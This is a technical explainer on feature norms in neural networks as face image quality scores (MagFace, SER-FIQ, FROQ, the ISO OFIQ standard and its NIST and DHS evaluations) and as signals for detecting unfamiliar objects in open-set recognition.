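At 60 degrees, the angle plus the margin exceeds 90 degrees once the norm passes 41, which breaks the condition in the proof. The best norm is still unique, because the sine of that sum falls very little beyond this point and the pressure to shorten the feature stays much stronger than the pressure to lengthen it.

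The best norm changes quickly between 40 and 50 degrees, where the margin lowers the correct person's score to that of the nearest wrong person, and hardly changes between 50 and 60 degrees. Once p is near zero, the pressure to shorten the feature vector cannot exceed 0.256, so even a very hard face has a best norm of about 11.6. The loss therefore pushes the network strongly to separate easy faces from borderline ones, but much less to rank the hard faces.

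Actual norms are less extreme. When Meng and colleagues measured 100,000 images from IJB-C, about 95% had norms between 24 and 36. The network computes every norm from the image using the same weights, so it cannot give each training image its ideal value. It also has no class centre for a new person's face. Because the proofs describe only what the loss favours in training, tests on new people are needed to show whether the norm works as a quality score.

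### Plain softmax, ArcFace and MagFace on the same data

Meng and colleagues trained three networks of the same design on MS1M-V2, a set of 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people. One used plain softmax with cross-entropy, one ArcFace and one MagFace. They plotted the feature norms of 512 images from the last training step against how hard each image was to recognise.

With plain softmax, an image's loss was almost independent of its norm. With ArcFace, easy faces had norms of all sizes, while hard faces had only fairly large ones, so the lowest norm at each level of difficulty fell as faces got easier. With MagFace, the norm was strongly and positively correlated with the cosine between a face and its class centre.

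The softmax result seems to contradict Ranjan and colleagues, who found that templates with low norms were much harder to match in a network trained with softmax, but the two studies measured difficulty differently. For softmax, Meng and colleagues used the training loss. By the end of training, a network fits most of its training images so well that their losses are all close to zero, which makes it difficult to tell hard faces from easy ones. Ranjan and colleagues measured errors on new people, in a benchmark chosen for its variety of poses and lighting. The sample of 512 images from a cleaned training set also probably contained few very poor pictures, and a narrow range of quality hides correlations.

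The ArcFace result also seems to be the opposite of the positive trend between norm and image quality that Kim and colleagues reported for ArcFace when they developed AdaFace. Both can be true, because a sharp picture of a face in an unusual pose has high image quality but is still hard to recognise. Meng and colleagues explain their lower bound by saying that hard faces need long vectors to fit inside the region the margin permits. This explanation is hard to accept because vector length does not affect ArcFace's loss, so the cause must lie elsewhere in training.

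The comparison therefore shows only that MagFace's norms correlate with difficulty on the training set, as its loss directly trains them to, and that plain networks' norms do not. Plain networks may still contain information about quality.

### Discarding the faces with short vectors

Researchers usually test a face quality score as Fu and colleagues did, by discarding the lowest-scoring images and measuring the false non-match rate among the rest. Plotting that rate against the share of images discarded gives the error-versus-discard curve, also called the error-versus-reject curve. A flat curve means the score does no better than discarding images at random, and a rising one means it removes useful images. Only the order of the scores matters, so the test can compare scores on different scales.

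Meng and colleagues compared the MagFace norm with three measures of general image quality, including BRISQUE, and with several scores designed for faces. The strongest rival was SER-FIQ. Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *SER-FIQ*, compute this score by passing the image through the recognition network 100 times, each time with a different random part switched off (a technique called dropout), and measuring the distances d between all pairs of the resulting vectors:

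q = 2 · sigmoid( −(2/100²) · Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) )

The sum runs over all pairs, so the quantity in brackets is almost exactly minus the average distance. The sigmoid function turns it into a number between 0 and 1. If all 100 vectors are identical, the quality is 1. An average distance of 0.2 gives a quality of 0.90, and an average distance of 1 gives 0.54. Like MagFace, SER-FIQ needs no quality labels, and it can be applied to an existing network. Repeating only the last layers reduces the computation.

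The curves for the MagFace norm were consistently the lowest on three benchmarks, with the match threshold set to accept one in 1,000 pairs of different people. This held whether an ArcFace network or the MagFace network did the matching, which suggests that the norm reflects more than the peculiarities of the network that produced it. The general image measures usually left more errors than the face-specific scores. Terhörst and colleagues had found that discarding images by the general measures often raised the error rate, which they attributed to the measures ignoring factors such as pose and occlusion.

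Fu and colleagues independently tested the same scores on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a benchmark of press photographs. The table gives the false non-match rates, in percent, after they discarded 20% and 40% of the images. The threshold again accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people.

| Score | ArcFace, 20% | ArcFace, 40% | SphereFace, 20% | SphereFace, 40% | FaceNet, 20% | FaceNet, 40% |
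|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace norm | 0.74 | 0.48 | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| SER-FIQ | 0.98 | 0.73 | 3.84 | 2.90 | 2.15 | 1.74 |
| BRISQUE | 1.08 | 1.11 | 5.36 | 4.80 | 2.84 | 3.25 |

The norm did better than SER-FIQ in every column, with the widest gaps for SphereFace and FaceNet. But this version of SER-FIQ ran on an ArcFace network, and Terhörst and colleagues recommend running it on the network that does the matching. The ArcFace columns are therefore the fairer comparison, and the difference there is about a quarter of a percentage point. With BRISQUE, discarding more images raised the error for two of the three networks.

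The norms also differed by pose. On CFP-FP, a benchmark that pairs frontal pictures with profiles, they peaked at about 28 for profile faces and about 34 for frontal ones. A sharp profile can thus receive a lower score than a frontal picture, which a measure of face utility should allow. In IJB-C, images with norms near 15 showed no face or a very noisy one. When Meng and colleagues sorted IJB-C images into eight groups by norm and averaged the faces in each, the average face became more detailed as the norm increased.

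Training the norm did not reduce recognition accuracy. On IJB-C, at a threshold that accepted one in a million pairs of different people, MagFace accepted 89.3% of same-person pairs and ArcFace 85.7%. At a threshold that accepted one in 10,000, the two were nearly equal, at 95.8% and 95.7%. Weighting each image in a template by its norm raised the MagFace figures to 90.2% and 96.0%. These gains came from small differences in margin, which ranged only from 0.46 to 0.53 radians on the training set in the best setting.

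### How MagFace ranks in later tests

Newer scores have overtaken MagFace on average, although it remains strong on ordinary photographs. In *FROQ*, Babnik, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared eleven scores on eight benchmarks with four recognition networks. They took the area under each curve from no images discarded to the lowest-scoring 20% discarded, and divided it by the area under a flat curve. A result of 1 means no improvement, and lower is better.

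MagFace averaged between 0.81 and 0.82, which put it seventh or eighth of the eleven with every network. The best score, eDifFIQA(L), averaged 0.75 to 0.76, and SER-FIQ was slightly ahead of MagFace at 0.80 to 0.82. The average conceals large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | MagFace's result across the four networks | MagFace's rank among eleven scores |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | 0.71 to 0.74 | second or third |
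| XQLFW | 0.90 to 0.96 | last with three of the networks |
| IJB-C | 0.87 to 0.92 | last with all four |

On XQLFW, whose images vary widely in quality, discarding images by MagFace's norm hardly helped. *ViT-FIQA* (Atzori, Boutros and Damer, 2025) reports the same weakness. With an ArcFace network matching the faces, the area under the whole curve on XQLFW was 0.40 for MagFace and 0.18 for SER-FIQ. The comparison favours SER-FIQ, because the benchmark's creators used SER-FIQ scores to select its images. But CR-FIQA had no such advantage and also did much better than MagFace, with areas of 0.21 and 0.24 for its two versions. On the other six benchmarks, the average areas were close, at 0.025 for MagFace, 0.024 for SER-FIQ and 0.022 for the best score.

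MagFace's last place on IJB-C is harder to explain, because Tu and colleagues found that on the same collection its norm had the highest correlation of any existing score with a face's similarity to the person's average vector. Their correlation covers single images across the full range of quality. FROQ's comparison discards only the lowest fifth, and on IJB-C it uses templates that combine several images. A score can rank most images well and still misplace the worst ones, which matter most when choosing what to discard. The worked example suggests this may happen with MagFace because the loss does little to make the network rank hard faces relative to one another.

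The results on BRIAR's surveillance footage support the same conclusion. MagFace's correlation fell almost to zero there, while two other existing scores, DifFIQA and CLIB-FIQA, kept correlations of 0.44 to 0.50. The footage therefore still contained usable information about quality that MagFace's norm did not capture.

FROQ also computes its score from norms, but it uses an ordinary recognition network, without training the norm to measure quality. The score is the average of the L2 norms of several intermediate layers, four or five per network, taken during normal use. To choose the layers, Babnik and colleagues assembled 500 face images and artificially degraded a third of them. They estimated each image's quality from how much its feature vector changed when they mirrored the picture, added slight noise or covered small squares of it. They then kept the layers whose norms ranked the images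 most like these estimates did.

FROQ averaged 0.77 to 0.79, better than MagFace with all four networks. With the AdaFace network, even the norm of the single best layer averaged 0.80, against 0.82 for MagFace. So norms encode quality even in networks that weren't trained for this, as the early reports had suggested, but the clearest signal may come before the final feature vector. FROQ has the advantage of using the same network that does the matching, while MagFace's norm comes from a separate one. FROQ also needs poor images to choose its layers well. When Babnik and colleagues left out the artificial degradation, its average with AdaFace worsened from 0.79 to 0.86.

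MagFace is still among the faster scores to compute. In the same study it took 8 milliseconds per image, compared with 11 for FROQ and 118 for SER-FIQ. If MagFace is also the recognition network, the score takes almost no extra computation.

Some newer methods keep MagFace's norm and add a second signal. In *Learning to Attract and Repel*, Belabbaci, Wani and Terhörst (2026) warn that blur, occlusion or lighting can inflate the norm of a face that nobody could identify. They keep MagFace's regulariser but set the margin using a weighted average of the norm and a quality score that a small added network learns from the feature vector.

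The MagFace loss needs a labelled identity for every training image, so it cannot train a network on images with no usable content. *AFID* (Oblak, Haraksim and Peer, 2026) applied the loss to fingermarks, the prints that investigators recover from crime scenes. A recovered image may show only a smudge or a patch of background, and the norm of such an unfamiliar input may have nothing to do with quality. *AFID* therefore added blank images, fingermarks with no visible ridges and pictures of everyday surfaces to the training set. For these images, a penalty of (a − 5)² on the norm a pulled it towards 5, below MagFace's lower limit of 10.

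## OFIQ: the norm as an official face quality score

Since 2025, an international standard for grading face photographs has relied on a feature norm. The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) funds Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ), a free software library that runs a MagFace network on a photograph. OFIQ converts the feature norm into a whole number from 0 to 100, called the unified quality score. It is the reference implementation of the standard, ISO/IEC 29794-5:2025, so developers of other software can check their results against its output.

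eu-LISA's *OFIQ* project page traces the idea to a 2019 report in which the European Commission's research centre called for a face quality measure that was open-source and independent of any vendor. eu-LISA is the agency that runs the EU's large databases for borders, visas, asylum and policing. BSI started the project in 2020 and hired the company secunet to write the software, which reached version 1.0.0 in November 2024.

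### From the norm to a whole number

OFIQ finds the face, locates 98 points on it and aligns it so that the eyes are level. The aligned face then passes through iResNet50, a mid-sized MagFace network. The default settings in the software's manual, *Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ)*, load a model file called magface_iresnet50_norm.

The final draft of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2024), divides the calculation into two steps. The first produces a native measure, such as the feature norm for the unified score, and the second maps that measure to the target range. Native measures of other properties have different units, such as degrees for head pose, and the mapping puts them all on one scale where higher is better.

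A mapping can be a straight line or a curve. In 2022, Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) showed both for a measure of the range of brightness in a face. The linear version multiplied the entropy of the brightness levels by 12.5, so 6 bits gave a score of 75 and 8 bits gave 100. The curved version gave very low scores below about 5 bits. Grother recommended choosing between them based on false non-match rates.

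An invented S-shaped curve shows how such a mapping would affect norms. For a norm a, let the score be:

score = 100 / (1 + exp(−(a − 25) / 3)), rounded to a whole number

| Norm | Score |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 |
| 22 | 27 |
| 28 | 73 |
| 34 | 95 |
| 40 | 99 |

A longer vector never gets a lower score, so discarding the images with the lowest scores removes the same ones as discarding those with the smallest norms, apart from ties. However, equal steps in the norm don't give equal steps in the score. Raising the norm from 22 to 28 adds 46 points here, while raising it from 34 to 40 adds only 4. A score of 80 therefore doesn't mean a face is twice as useful as one with a score of 40, and it isn't the probability of a correct match.

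### Why the project chose MagFace

MagFace had a strong record on ordinary photographs when the project was selecting its methods. An updated version of the survey *Face Image Quality Assessment* (2020) compared 14 scores on the press photographs in LFW, and MagFace clearly came first. *Unified Quality Score based on MagFace* (Merkle, 2023) describes secunet's own test, which used 50,000 images from VGGFace2 and two commercial and two open recognition systems. When ArcFace did the matching, the largest MagFace network performed about as well as the best rival scores. Merkle favoured a version of iResNet50 trained with 16-bit numbers, which needed about a fifth of the largest network's processing time.

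Licensing also narrowed the choice, because the project wanted software that companies could build into their products. According to the project's survey, *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022), MagFace had a permissive licence, while the licences of CR-FIQA and SER-FIQ ruled out commercial use. CR-FIQA and SER-FIQ did much better than MagFace on XQLFW's varied images, so the official score isn't necessarily the most accurate.

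### Who uses the score, and what happens to a poor photograph

eu-LISA's *OFIQ* FAQ lists three intended uses. The first is checking a portrait for an identity document, which may have to serve for ten years and be clear enough for a human examiner. The second is enrolling someone in a database for later recognition, for instance at a border kiosk. The third is checking a live picture just before a system compares it with a stored one, as at an automated passport gate.

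The standard sets no minimum score for any of these uses. A separate technical report, ISO/IEC 25722, is to recommend thresholds for each, but the operator decides which scores are too low and what to do about them. A kiosk might take another picture, and a passport office might ask the applicant for a new one. Neither the standard nor OFIQ requires a system to turn the person away.

The Entry/Exit System, the EU's register of travellers crossing its external Schengen borders, is the most prominent potential user. It began operating on 12 October 2025 and stores a face image and fingerprints for each traveller. EU rules already require its face images to meet an older ISO standard for frontal portraits, and OFIQ's developers took that requirement as their main guideline. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration* reported in January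 2026 that eu-LISA had not yet connected OFIQ to any of its systems but planned to do so "in the foreseeable future".

Christoph Busch, a biometrics researcher at Hochschule Darmstadt who works on the project, predicted in July that OFIQ would probably replace proprietary quality software wherever agencies use it (Busch 2026, *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ*). Interest extends beyond border agencies. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, has published *python-ofiq*, a package for calling the library from Python.

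BSI plans to complete OFIQ 2.0 by the end of 2027. The developers are replacing the face detector and improving the measures of background, lighting and head pose. They also want to add checks for motion blur and for whether the person is looking at the camera. They have not announced a replacement for MagFace, and Busch's July slides still list it as the source of the unified score. The score could shift slightly anyway, because a new detector or new landmarks may change how OFIQ crops and aligns the face.

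### Why the standard adds component measures

Different problems with a photograph can produce the same norm, so a traveller whose photograph scores 26 doesn't know whether to turn their head, take off their sunglasses or move into better light. The standard therefore adds quality components, each of which measures one property. *FaceOracle* (2025) explains that the standard divides these into capture-related components, such as uneven lighting and overexposure, and subject-related ones, such as pose and expression.

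Many of the components are simple measurements. To check whether the mouth is closed, OFIQ divides the largest distance between the lips by the distance from the midpoint of the eyes to the chin. To measure occlusion, OFIQ uses a network to mark which parts of the face are covered, then calculates the fraction that remains visible. Sharpness is harder to define, so secunet trained a classifier on the outputs of several filters that respond to edges and fine detail.

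The components also check rules that have little to do with recognition. Merkle notes that some requirements reduce matching errors, while others come from regulations such as those for passport photographs. A cluttered background can break passport rules without making the face harder to recognise, so a photograph with a long feature vector can still be unacceptable.

The components vary in reliability. *Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ)* (Merkle, 2025) lists their ranks in NIST's tests. The check for open eyes ranked first of 22 algorithms, the check for occlusion first of 20, sharpness fifth of 34, and compression damage tenth of 20. The estimate of how far the head tilts up or down ranked anywhere from fourth to 34th of 36, depending on the test images, and Merkle attributes much of this to errors in face detection. An operator may therefore know from the unified score that a photograph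 is poor but get the wrong explanation from the components.

Merkle suggested combining the norm with the components to better predict recognition errors. That would require a large training set labelled with comparison scores. The current unified score still uses only MagFace.

### A top ranking at NIST and a poor result at Homeland Security

NIST tests the unified score with the error-versus-discard curve from the previous section. Yang (2025), in *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, illustrates the method with eight pairs of images, each showing the same person twice:

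| Quality score | Did the pair match? |
|---|---|
| 97 | yes |
| 94 | yes |
| 74 | no |
| 68 | yes |
| 57 | yes |
| 32 | no |
| 29 | yes |
| 27 | no |

Three of the eight pairs fail to match, so the error rate is 37.5%. Discarding the lowest-scoring image lowers it to two in seven, or 28.6%. Discarding the next one raises it to 33.3%, because its pair would have matched. Discarding a third lowers it to 20%, with the failure at quality 74 still remaining.

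NIST compared photographs taken at the border with visa photographs and combined the results of 15 recognition algorithms. The false non-match rate was 5% before any images were discarded. Discarding images by OFIQ's score lowered the error more than using either of two other scores that secunet had submitted. Yang's chart covers discards of up to 10%, and its error scale runs from 5% down to 2.5%, which suggests that about half the failures remained after 10% of the images were discarded. With a perfect score, discarding 5% of the images would have removed all the failures.

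That was still a good result compared with other algorithms. Merkle reported in April 2025 that OFIQ's unified score ranked first of 52 algorithms by the error rate left after discarding 5%. Rankings depend on the amount discarded and change as companies submit new algorithms. In September 2025, Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests resume* named other developers as leaders, with Fraunhofer IGD first when NIST discarded only 1%. In July 2026, Busch still described OFIQ as the best performer on NIST's curves.

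NIST also tests the algorithms on kiosk pictures, which have more varied poses, lighting and backgrounds. Algorithms do worse on these than on the border photographs, which fits the drop in MagFace's performance on difficult images in academic tests.

Yevgeniy Sirotin and colleagues reached a much less favourable verdict in a study for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which tested OFIQ with 16 commercial recognition systems. They concluded that the unified score "provides extremely limited utility" for the department's purposes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases*. The systems accurately matched faces that OFIQ had given very low scores, and filtering by score did not substantially reduce errors. Taking another picture sometimes brought no significant gain in quality. They thought OFIQ might still help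 choose the best of several pictures of the same person.

Busch objected that the dataset's size and the choice of recognition systems made the study less relevant to OFIQ's users. Both results can still be right, because the value of a quality score depends on how often the recogniser fails. Suppose 10,000 genuine travellers pass through a gate and the system rejects the lowest-scoring 5% of their pictures, or 500. If the recogniser would have failed on 5% of the travellers, all 500 rejections could be justified. If it would have failed on only 0.2%, or 20 people, even a perfect score would reject at least 480 pictures that would have matched. NIST's ranking shows which score orders the images best when failures are fairly common, but it is little help in deciding whether filtering is worthwhile with a recogniser that rarely fails.

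The gap between quality scores and matching performance may be growing. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, September 2026) drew on tests by NIST, DHS and the UN refugee agency and reported that poor scores do not always predict matching failures. MagFace's norm reflects which faces are difficult for its 2021 network, but a newer recogniser may handle the same faces easily.

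### Differences between demographic groups

A quality score can treat groups unequally if it is lower for one group's photographs even though the recogniser matches both groups equally well. Suppose a threshold rejects 3% of pictures in one group and 6% in another, and the recogniser would have failed equally often in both. The second group then has to retake photographs twice as often, with no improvement in recognition. If the recogniser does fail more often for the second group, the lower scores are accurate, but the burden still falls unequally.

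The best-documented differences in OFIQ concern exposure. eu-LISA acknowledges that the measures of under- and overexposure vary with skin colour, and new versions are in development for OFIQ 2.0. According to Grother, part of the problem is that dark skin reflects less diffuse light and produces stronger highlights, which makes it harder to photograph well. Where this is the cause, better lighting or camera settings could help more than a different formula.

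Evidence of demographic bias in the unified score has to come from comparing the norms of different groups. NIST added a demographic analysis of the score to its reports in November 2024, and Busch describes a 2026 study by Utcke and colleagues that used more than 100,000 operational images taken for identity documents. Average scores may differ because the groups' photographs differ in lighting, pose or camera, so a difference does not by itself show that the norm is biased. To separate these causes, researchers also need to know how often each group's photographs fail to match at the same score. Busch's team has begun to address the measurement problem with a dataset that includes colorimeter readings of each person's skin colour and photographs of each person at five exposure levels.

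Limited variation between demographic groups is now a criterion for choosing algorithms for OFIQ 2.0. It was not one for the first version.

### Masks, non-faces and morphed faces

Masks are the clearest case of an unusual input that should lower the score. *The Effect of Wearing a Face Mask on Face Image Quality* (2021) compared several quality scores, including MagFace's norm, on bare faces, faces in real masks and faces with digitally added masks. Masks lowered the scores, broadly in line with their effect on recognition. This is evidence that the scores fall when information about the face is lost, but it does not show that they fall because a mask is unfamiliar, since a hand or scarf over the mouth removes much of the same information. Unlike the norm, OFIQ's occlusion component can identify the covered area.

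Pictures without a face usually do not reach MagFace. OFIQ's detector discards any candidate face with a confidence below 0.4 or a width below 1% of the image, and UNICEF's package returns a separate error when face detection fails. For these pictures, the norm matters only when the detector mistakes something else for a face. Meng and colleagues found short vectors for some images without faces, but MagFace's training does not require this. Oblak and colleagues therefore added images without fingermarks to their fingermark training set.

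Morphed faces are a harder problem. A morph blends photographs of two people so that both can match the result, which could let them share a passport. The forger wants a sharp, frontal portrait that a recogniser matches easily, and MagFace's training favours a long vector for such pictures. Visible blending errors might lower the score, but a well-made morph should score like an ordinary portrait. NIST accordingly tests morph detection separately from image quality. Synthetic portraits of people who do not exist pose the same problem, because they too can be clear and easy to tell apart from other faces.

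## Objects a classifier never learned: the familiarity hypothesis

A face quality score grades pictures that nearly always show a face, but a classifier of everyday objects may receive a picture of anything. It has to recognise the classes it learned and reject everything else, a task called open-set recognition. The feature norm helps with this task in many networks, although in some large ImageNet classifiers new objects have longer feature vectors than familiar ones.

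### Unknown characters close to the origin

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trained a small network to classify handwritten digits using only two features, so that they could plot each image as a point on a plane. They then tested it on characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The digits formed ten lobes stretching away from the origin, and the unknown characters often lay closer in. The average norm was 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for unknown characters, with standard deviations of 27.5 and 18.5, so the two groups overlapped.

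The network still assigned most of the unknown characters to some digit with high confidence. A vector can be much shorter than usual and still produce near certainty, as in the three-class example at norm 10. A confidence threshold therefore worked badly. When it let through 1% of the Devanagari characters, the network accepted and correctly classified only 7.8% of the digits.

### Training the gap with Objectosphere

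To widen the gap, Dhamija and colleagues added background images that belong to none of the classes to the training set. For the digit network, they used handwritten letters. Their entropic open-set loss keeps ordinary cross-entropy for the digits. For a background image, it averages −log pₖ over all the classes, and this average is lowest when every class has the same probability.

If the last layer has no biases, a feature vector of length zero achieves this, because every logit is then zero. A long vector can achieve it too, by lying at right angles to the weights of every class. The Objectosphere loss rules out the long vectors by adding a penalty on the norm:

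known image: cross-entropy + λ · max(ξ − ‖f‖, 0)²

background image: average of −log pₖ + λ · ‖f‖²

Here ξ is the smallest norm a known image can have without a penalty, and λ sets the penalty's strength. If ξ is 50, a digit with a norm of 30 gets a penalty of 400λ, and a digit with a norm of 60 gets none. A letter with a norm of 5 gets a penalty of 25λ, and its loss is lowest only when its feature vector is zero.

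With the entropic loss, the average norms were 50.1 for digits and 1.5 for unknown images. With Objectosphere they were 76.8 and 2.2. The table shows the percentage of known images that the network accepted and classified correctly when the threshold let through 1% of the unknown images. The "extra class" column shows a common alternative, in which the network learns one additional class for all background images.

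| Known classes | Unknown images | Cross-entropy | Extra class | Entropic loss | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 7.8 | 75.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46.0 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | New CIFAR-100 classes | 23.4 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 36.0 |

On the digits, nearly all of the improvement came from adding background images and training the network to give them equal probabilities for every digit. The explicit penalty on the norm added less than a point. The two-feature design also favours short vectors, because the weights of the ten digits point all around the plane and only a vector of zero length can score them all equally. In a network with more features, a nonzero vector can also give equal scores.

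The photographs give better evidence about the norm itself. Multiplying the confidence by the norm raised the Objectosphere results from 50.7% to 54.5% for house numbers and from 36.0% to 43.3% for new CIFAR-100 classes. The norm therefore contained information about unfamiliarity that the confidence did not. Even so, rejecting 99% of the images from new classes also meant losing more than half of the network's correct answers on familiar classes.

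The choice of background images also matters. When Dhamija and colleagues trained the digit network with letters as background, it learned to reject photographs too, but training with photographs did not teach it to reject letters, which look much more like digits. So an engineer has to anticipate the most confusing unknown inputs, which is hard for a system that may encounter anything.

Face recognition has a similar problem when a system must separate enrolled people from strangers. A stranger's face is new to the system, but faces in general are familiar to it, so the stranger's feature vector need not have a low norm. *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023) reports considerable overlap between the norms of enrolled and unknown people on UCCS, a surveillance benchmark. Much of the overlap remained after training a small additional network with softmax,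 which gave low norms to background detections but to only about half of the strangers. Training with Objectosphere loss separated the groups better.

### How the gap opens during ordinary training

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, without any background images, and tracked the average feature norm of test images from those six classes and from the other four. All the images had feature vectors of similar length at the start, but the vectors of the known classes grew much more during training than those of the unknown classes.

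Vaze and colleagues attribute the shorter feature vectors of objects from new classes to cross-entropy training, which lengthens the vectors of correctly classified images and shortens those of misclassified ones. They suggest that the network treats an object from a new class like one of the hard, misclassified training images. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since some new objects may look like easy members of a known class. Park and colleagues instead derive the difference in length from the confidence of a classifier hidden within the network.

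Softmax discards much of the norm's information, so Vaze and colleagues proposed using the largest logit as the familiarity score. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 93.6%, compared with 90.1% for the largest softmax probability. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, the scores were 83.0% and 82.7%. They also found that the norm alone worked well on CIFAR-10.

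Better training made a larger difference than the choice of score. On TinyImageNet, longer training, stronger alterations to the training images and other standard improvements raised accuracy on known classes from 64.3% to 84.2%, and the AUROC of the largest logit from 69.6% to 83.0%. Across several datasets and training methods, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. A network that is better at distinguishing its own classes is usually also better at detecting unfamiliar ones, perhaps because it has learned more useful features.

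### Missing features instead of new ones

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that these scores are low for new objects mainly because the features of familiar objects are missing, not because the network has detected anything new in the picture.

Suppose five features respond to a zebra: its stripes, mane, hooves, muzzle and long legs. Each has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 for the zebra class, so the zebra's logit is 5 and its feature norm is about 4.5. An okapi activates only the stripe and hoof features, which gives a logit of 2 and a norm of about 2.8. The network never learned a feature for the okapi's reddish-brown coat, so the coat adds nothing to either number. A zebra with the other three features hidden would have the same logit and norm, so neither number can distinguish a new animal from a partly hidden zebra.

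Dietterich and Guyer first counted active features in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images of those classes had about ten features with an activation above 1, while images of the other four classes, whose feature vectors were shorter, had about six.

They then tested whether the missing features belonged to the object or the background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and dogs, and set aside seven others, including cats, cars and sofas. The pictures came partly from PASCAL VOC, a collection that marks the outline of each object. They used these outlines to blur the object in each picture of a known class, leaving the background sharp. Features that became less active after blurring had been responding to the object's presence, while those that became more active were responding to its absence.

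A feature's effect on the logit also depends on the sign of its weight, which gives four kinds of feature. The table shows how much each kind lowered the largest logit for one picture of a new object, compared with an average picture of the predicted class.

| The feature responds to | Its weight counts | Reduction in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| the object's presence | for the class | 6.23 |
| the object's absence | against the class | 1.11 |
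| the object's presence | against the class | 0.13 |
| the object's absence | for the class | 0.05 |

Most of the reduction in this picture's score came from expected features that failed to respond. The features that respond to an object and count against the class contributed almost nothing, although they should have had a large effect if the network had detected something foreign to the class. Dietterich and Guyer chose this picture because it had the lowest score, but the features in the top row also explained nearly all the differences among the 857 pictures of new objects. In the pictures that the network scored as least novel, those features were more active than in an average picture of a known class.

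The four groups leave out features that blurring barely changed, which could include a feature that responded only to new objects. The experiment therefore does not rule out every contribution from novelty, but a comparison with DICE, a detection method, makes a large contribution unlikely. DICE removes 90% of the last layer's weights, including all the negative ones, and keeps only those that contribute most to each class. It scored within about four points of the largest logit on every dataset that Dietterich and Guyer tried.

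### Three predictions from the hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer reasoned that a score based on each class's own features should work better than one that treats every feature as relevant. They compared the largest logit with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. The results are AUROCs in percent. The easy and hard ImageNet tests come from Vaze and colleagues, who chose 1,000 new classes for each test based on how closely they are related to the known classes.

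| Dataset | Largest logit | Largest probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 new classes | 88.3 | 87.8 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 known and 10 new | 75.7 | 72.6 | 54.0 |
| ImageNette, 6 known and 4 new | 81.4 | 78.4 | 45.4 |
| ImageNet, easy | 81.8 | 78.5 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet, hard | 73.2 | 71.8 | 51.5 |

The distance was sometimes no better than guessing at detecting new objects. A new object may lie in an ordinary part of the feature space if the network has no features for what makes it new.

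They also predicted that hiding a familiar object would make it look novel. On the PASCAL pictures, the largest logit separated known from new objects with an AUROC of 67.1%. When they blurred the known objects and left the new ones sharp, the AUROC fell to 54.0%, so the detector could barely distinguish blurred familiar objects from sharp unfamiliar ones. Similarly, a mask or a blurred picture lowers the score for a face, even when the person is just as familiar.

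Their last prediction was that learning additional classes would improve detection, because the network would have more features that a new object could fail to activate. They trained one network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and another on the same ten plus 80 more. When they used only the logits of the original ten classes, the AUROC for detecting ten further classes rose from 75.7% with the first network to 88.6% with the second. New objects still activated fewer features than known ones. The result fits the hypothesis, but the second network also had nine times as many training images, and Vaze and colleagues showed that better training alone improves detection.

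Dietterich and Guyer compare the networks to kittens in a 1970 experiment. The kittens grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines, and afterwards were almost blind to lines in the other direction. Similarly, training does little to give a network features for variation that its training images lack.

### New objects beside familiar ones, and new objects that resemble them

The hypothesis implies that a familiar object can hide a new one in the same picture. If the okapi stands next to a zebra, the zebra supplies all five features, so the logit is again 5 and the norm is at least as large as for the zebra alone. Dietterich and Guyer predicted this failure but did not test it. They recommend first finding the separate objects in a picture and then scoring each one.

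That helps only if the object detector preserves what makes the new object different. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) argues that training does not push a detector's later layers to preserve this information, because it never requires them to tell unknown objects apart. The method therefore uses features from just before the layers that serve only the known classes.

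Scoring objects separately does not help with a new object that shares most of its features with a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which the network classifies the new object with high confidence as a similar category it has learned. A better photograph can make the mistake worse by showing the shared features more clearly.

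Vaze and colleagues used a dataset of bird species to test how a new class's resemblance to known ones affects detection. Each picture is labeled for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and the researchers ranked new species by how many attributes they shared with known ones. Using the largest logit as the detection score gave an AUROC of 88.3% for the less similar species and 79.3% for the more similar ones. For aircraft models, the figures were 90.7% and 82.3%. For ImageNet, with similarity measured by distance in a tree of categories, they were 78.7% and 72.8%. Detection remained much better than chance even for similar classes.

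### The drift towards a constant answer

An image can also be unfamiliar because it shows a known object in an unfamiliar form, such as a sketch or a noisy photograph. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied mainly this kind of change in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often converge on a single answer close to the optimal constant solution, which is the best prediction the network could make without using the input.

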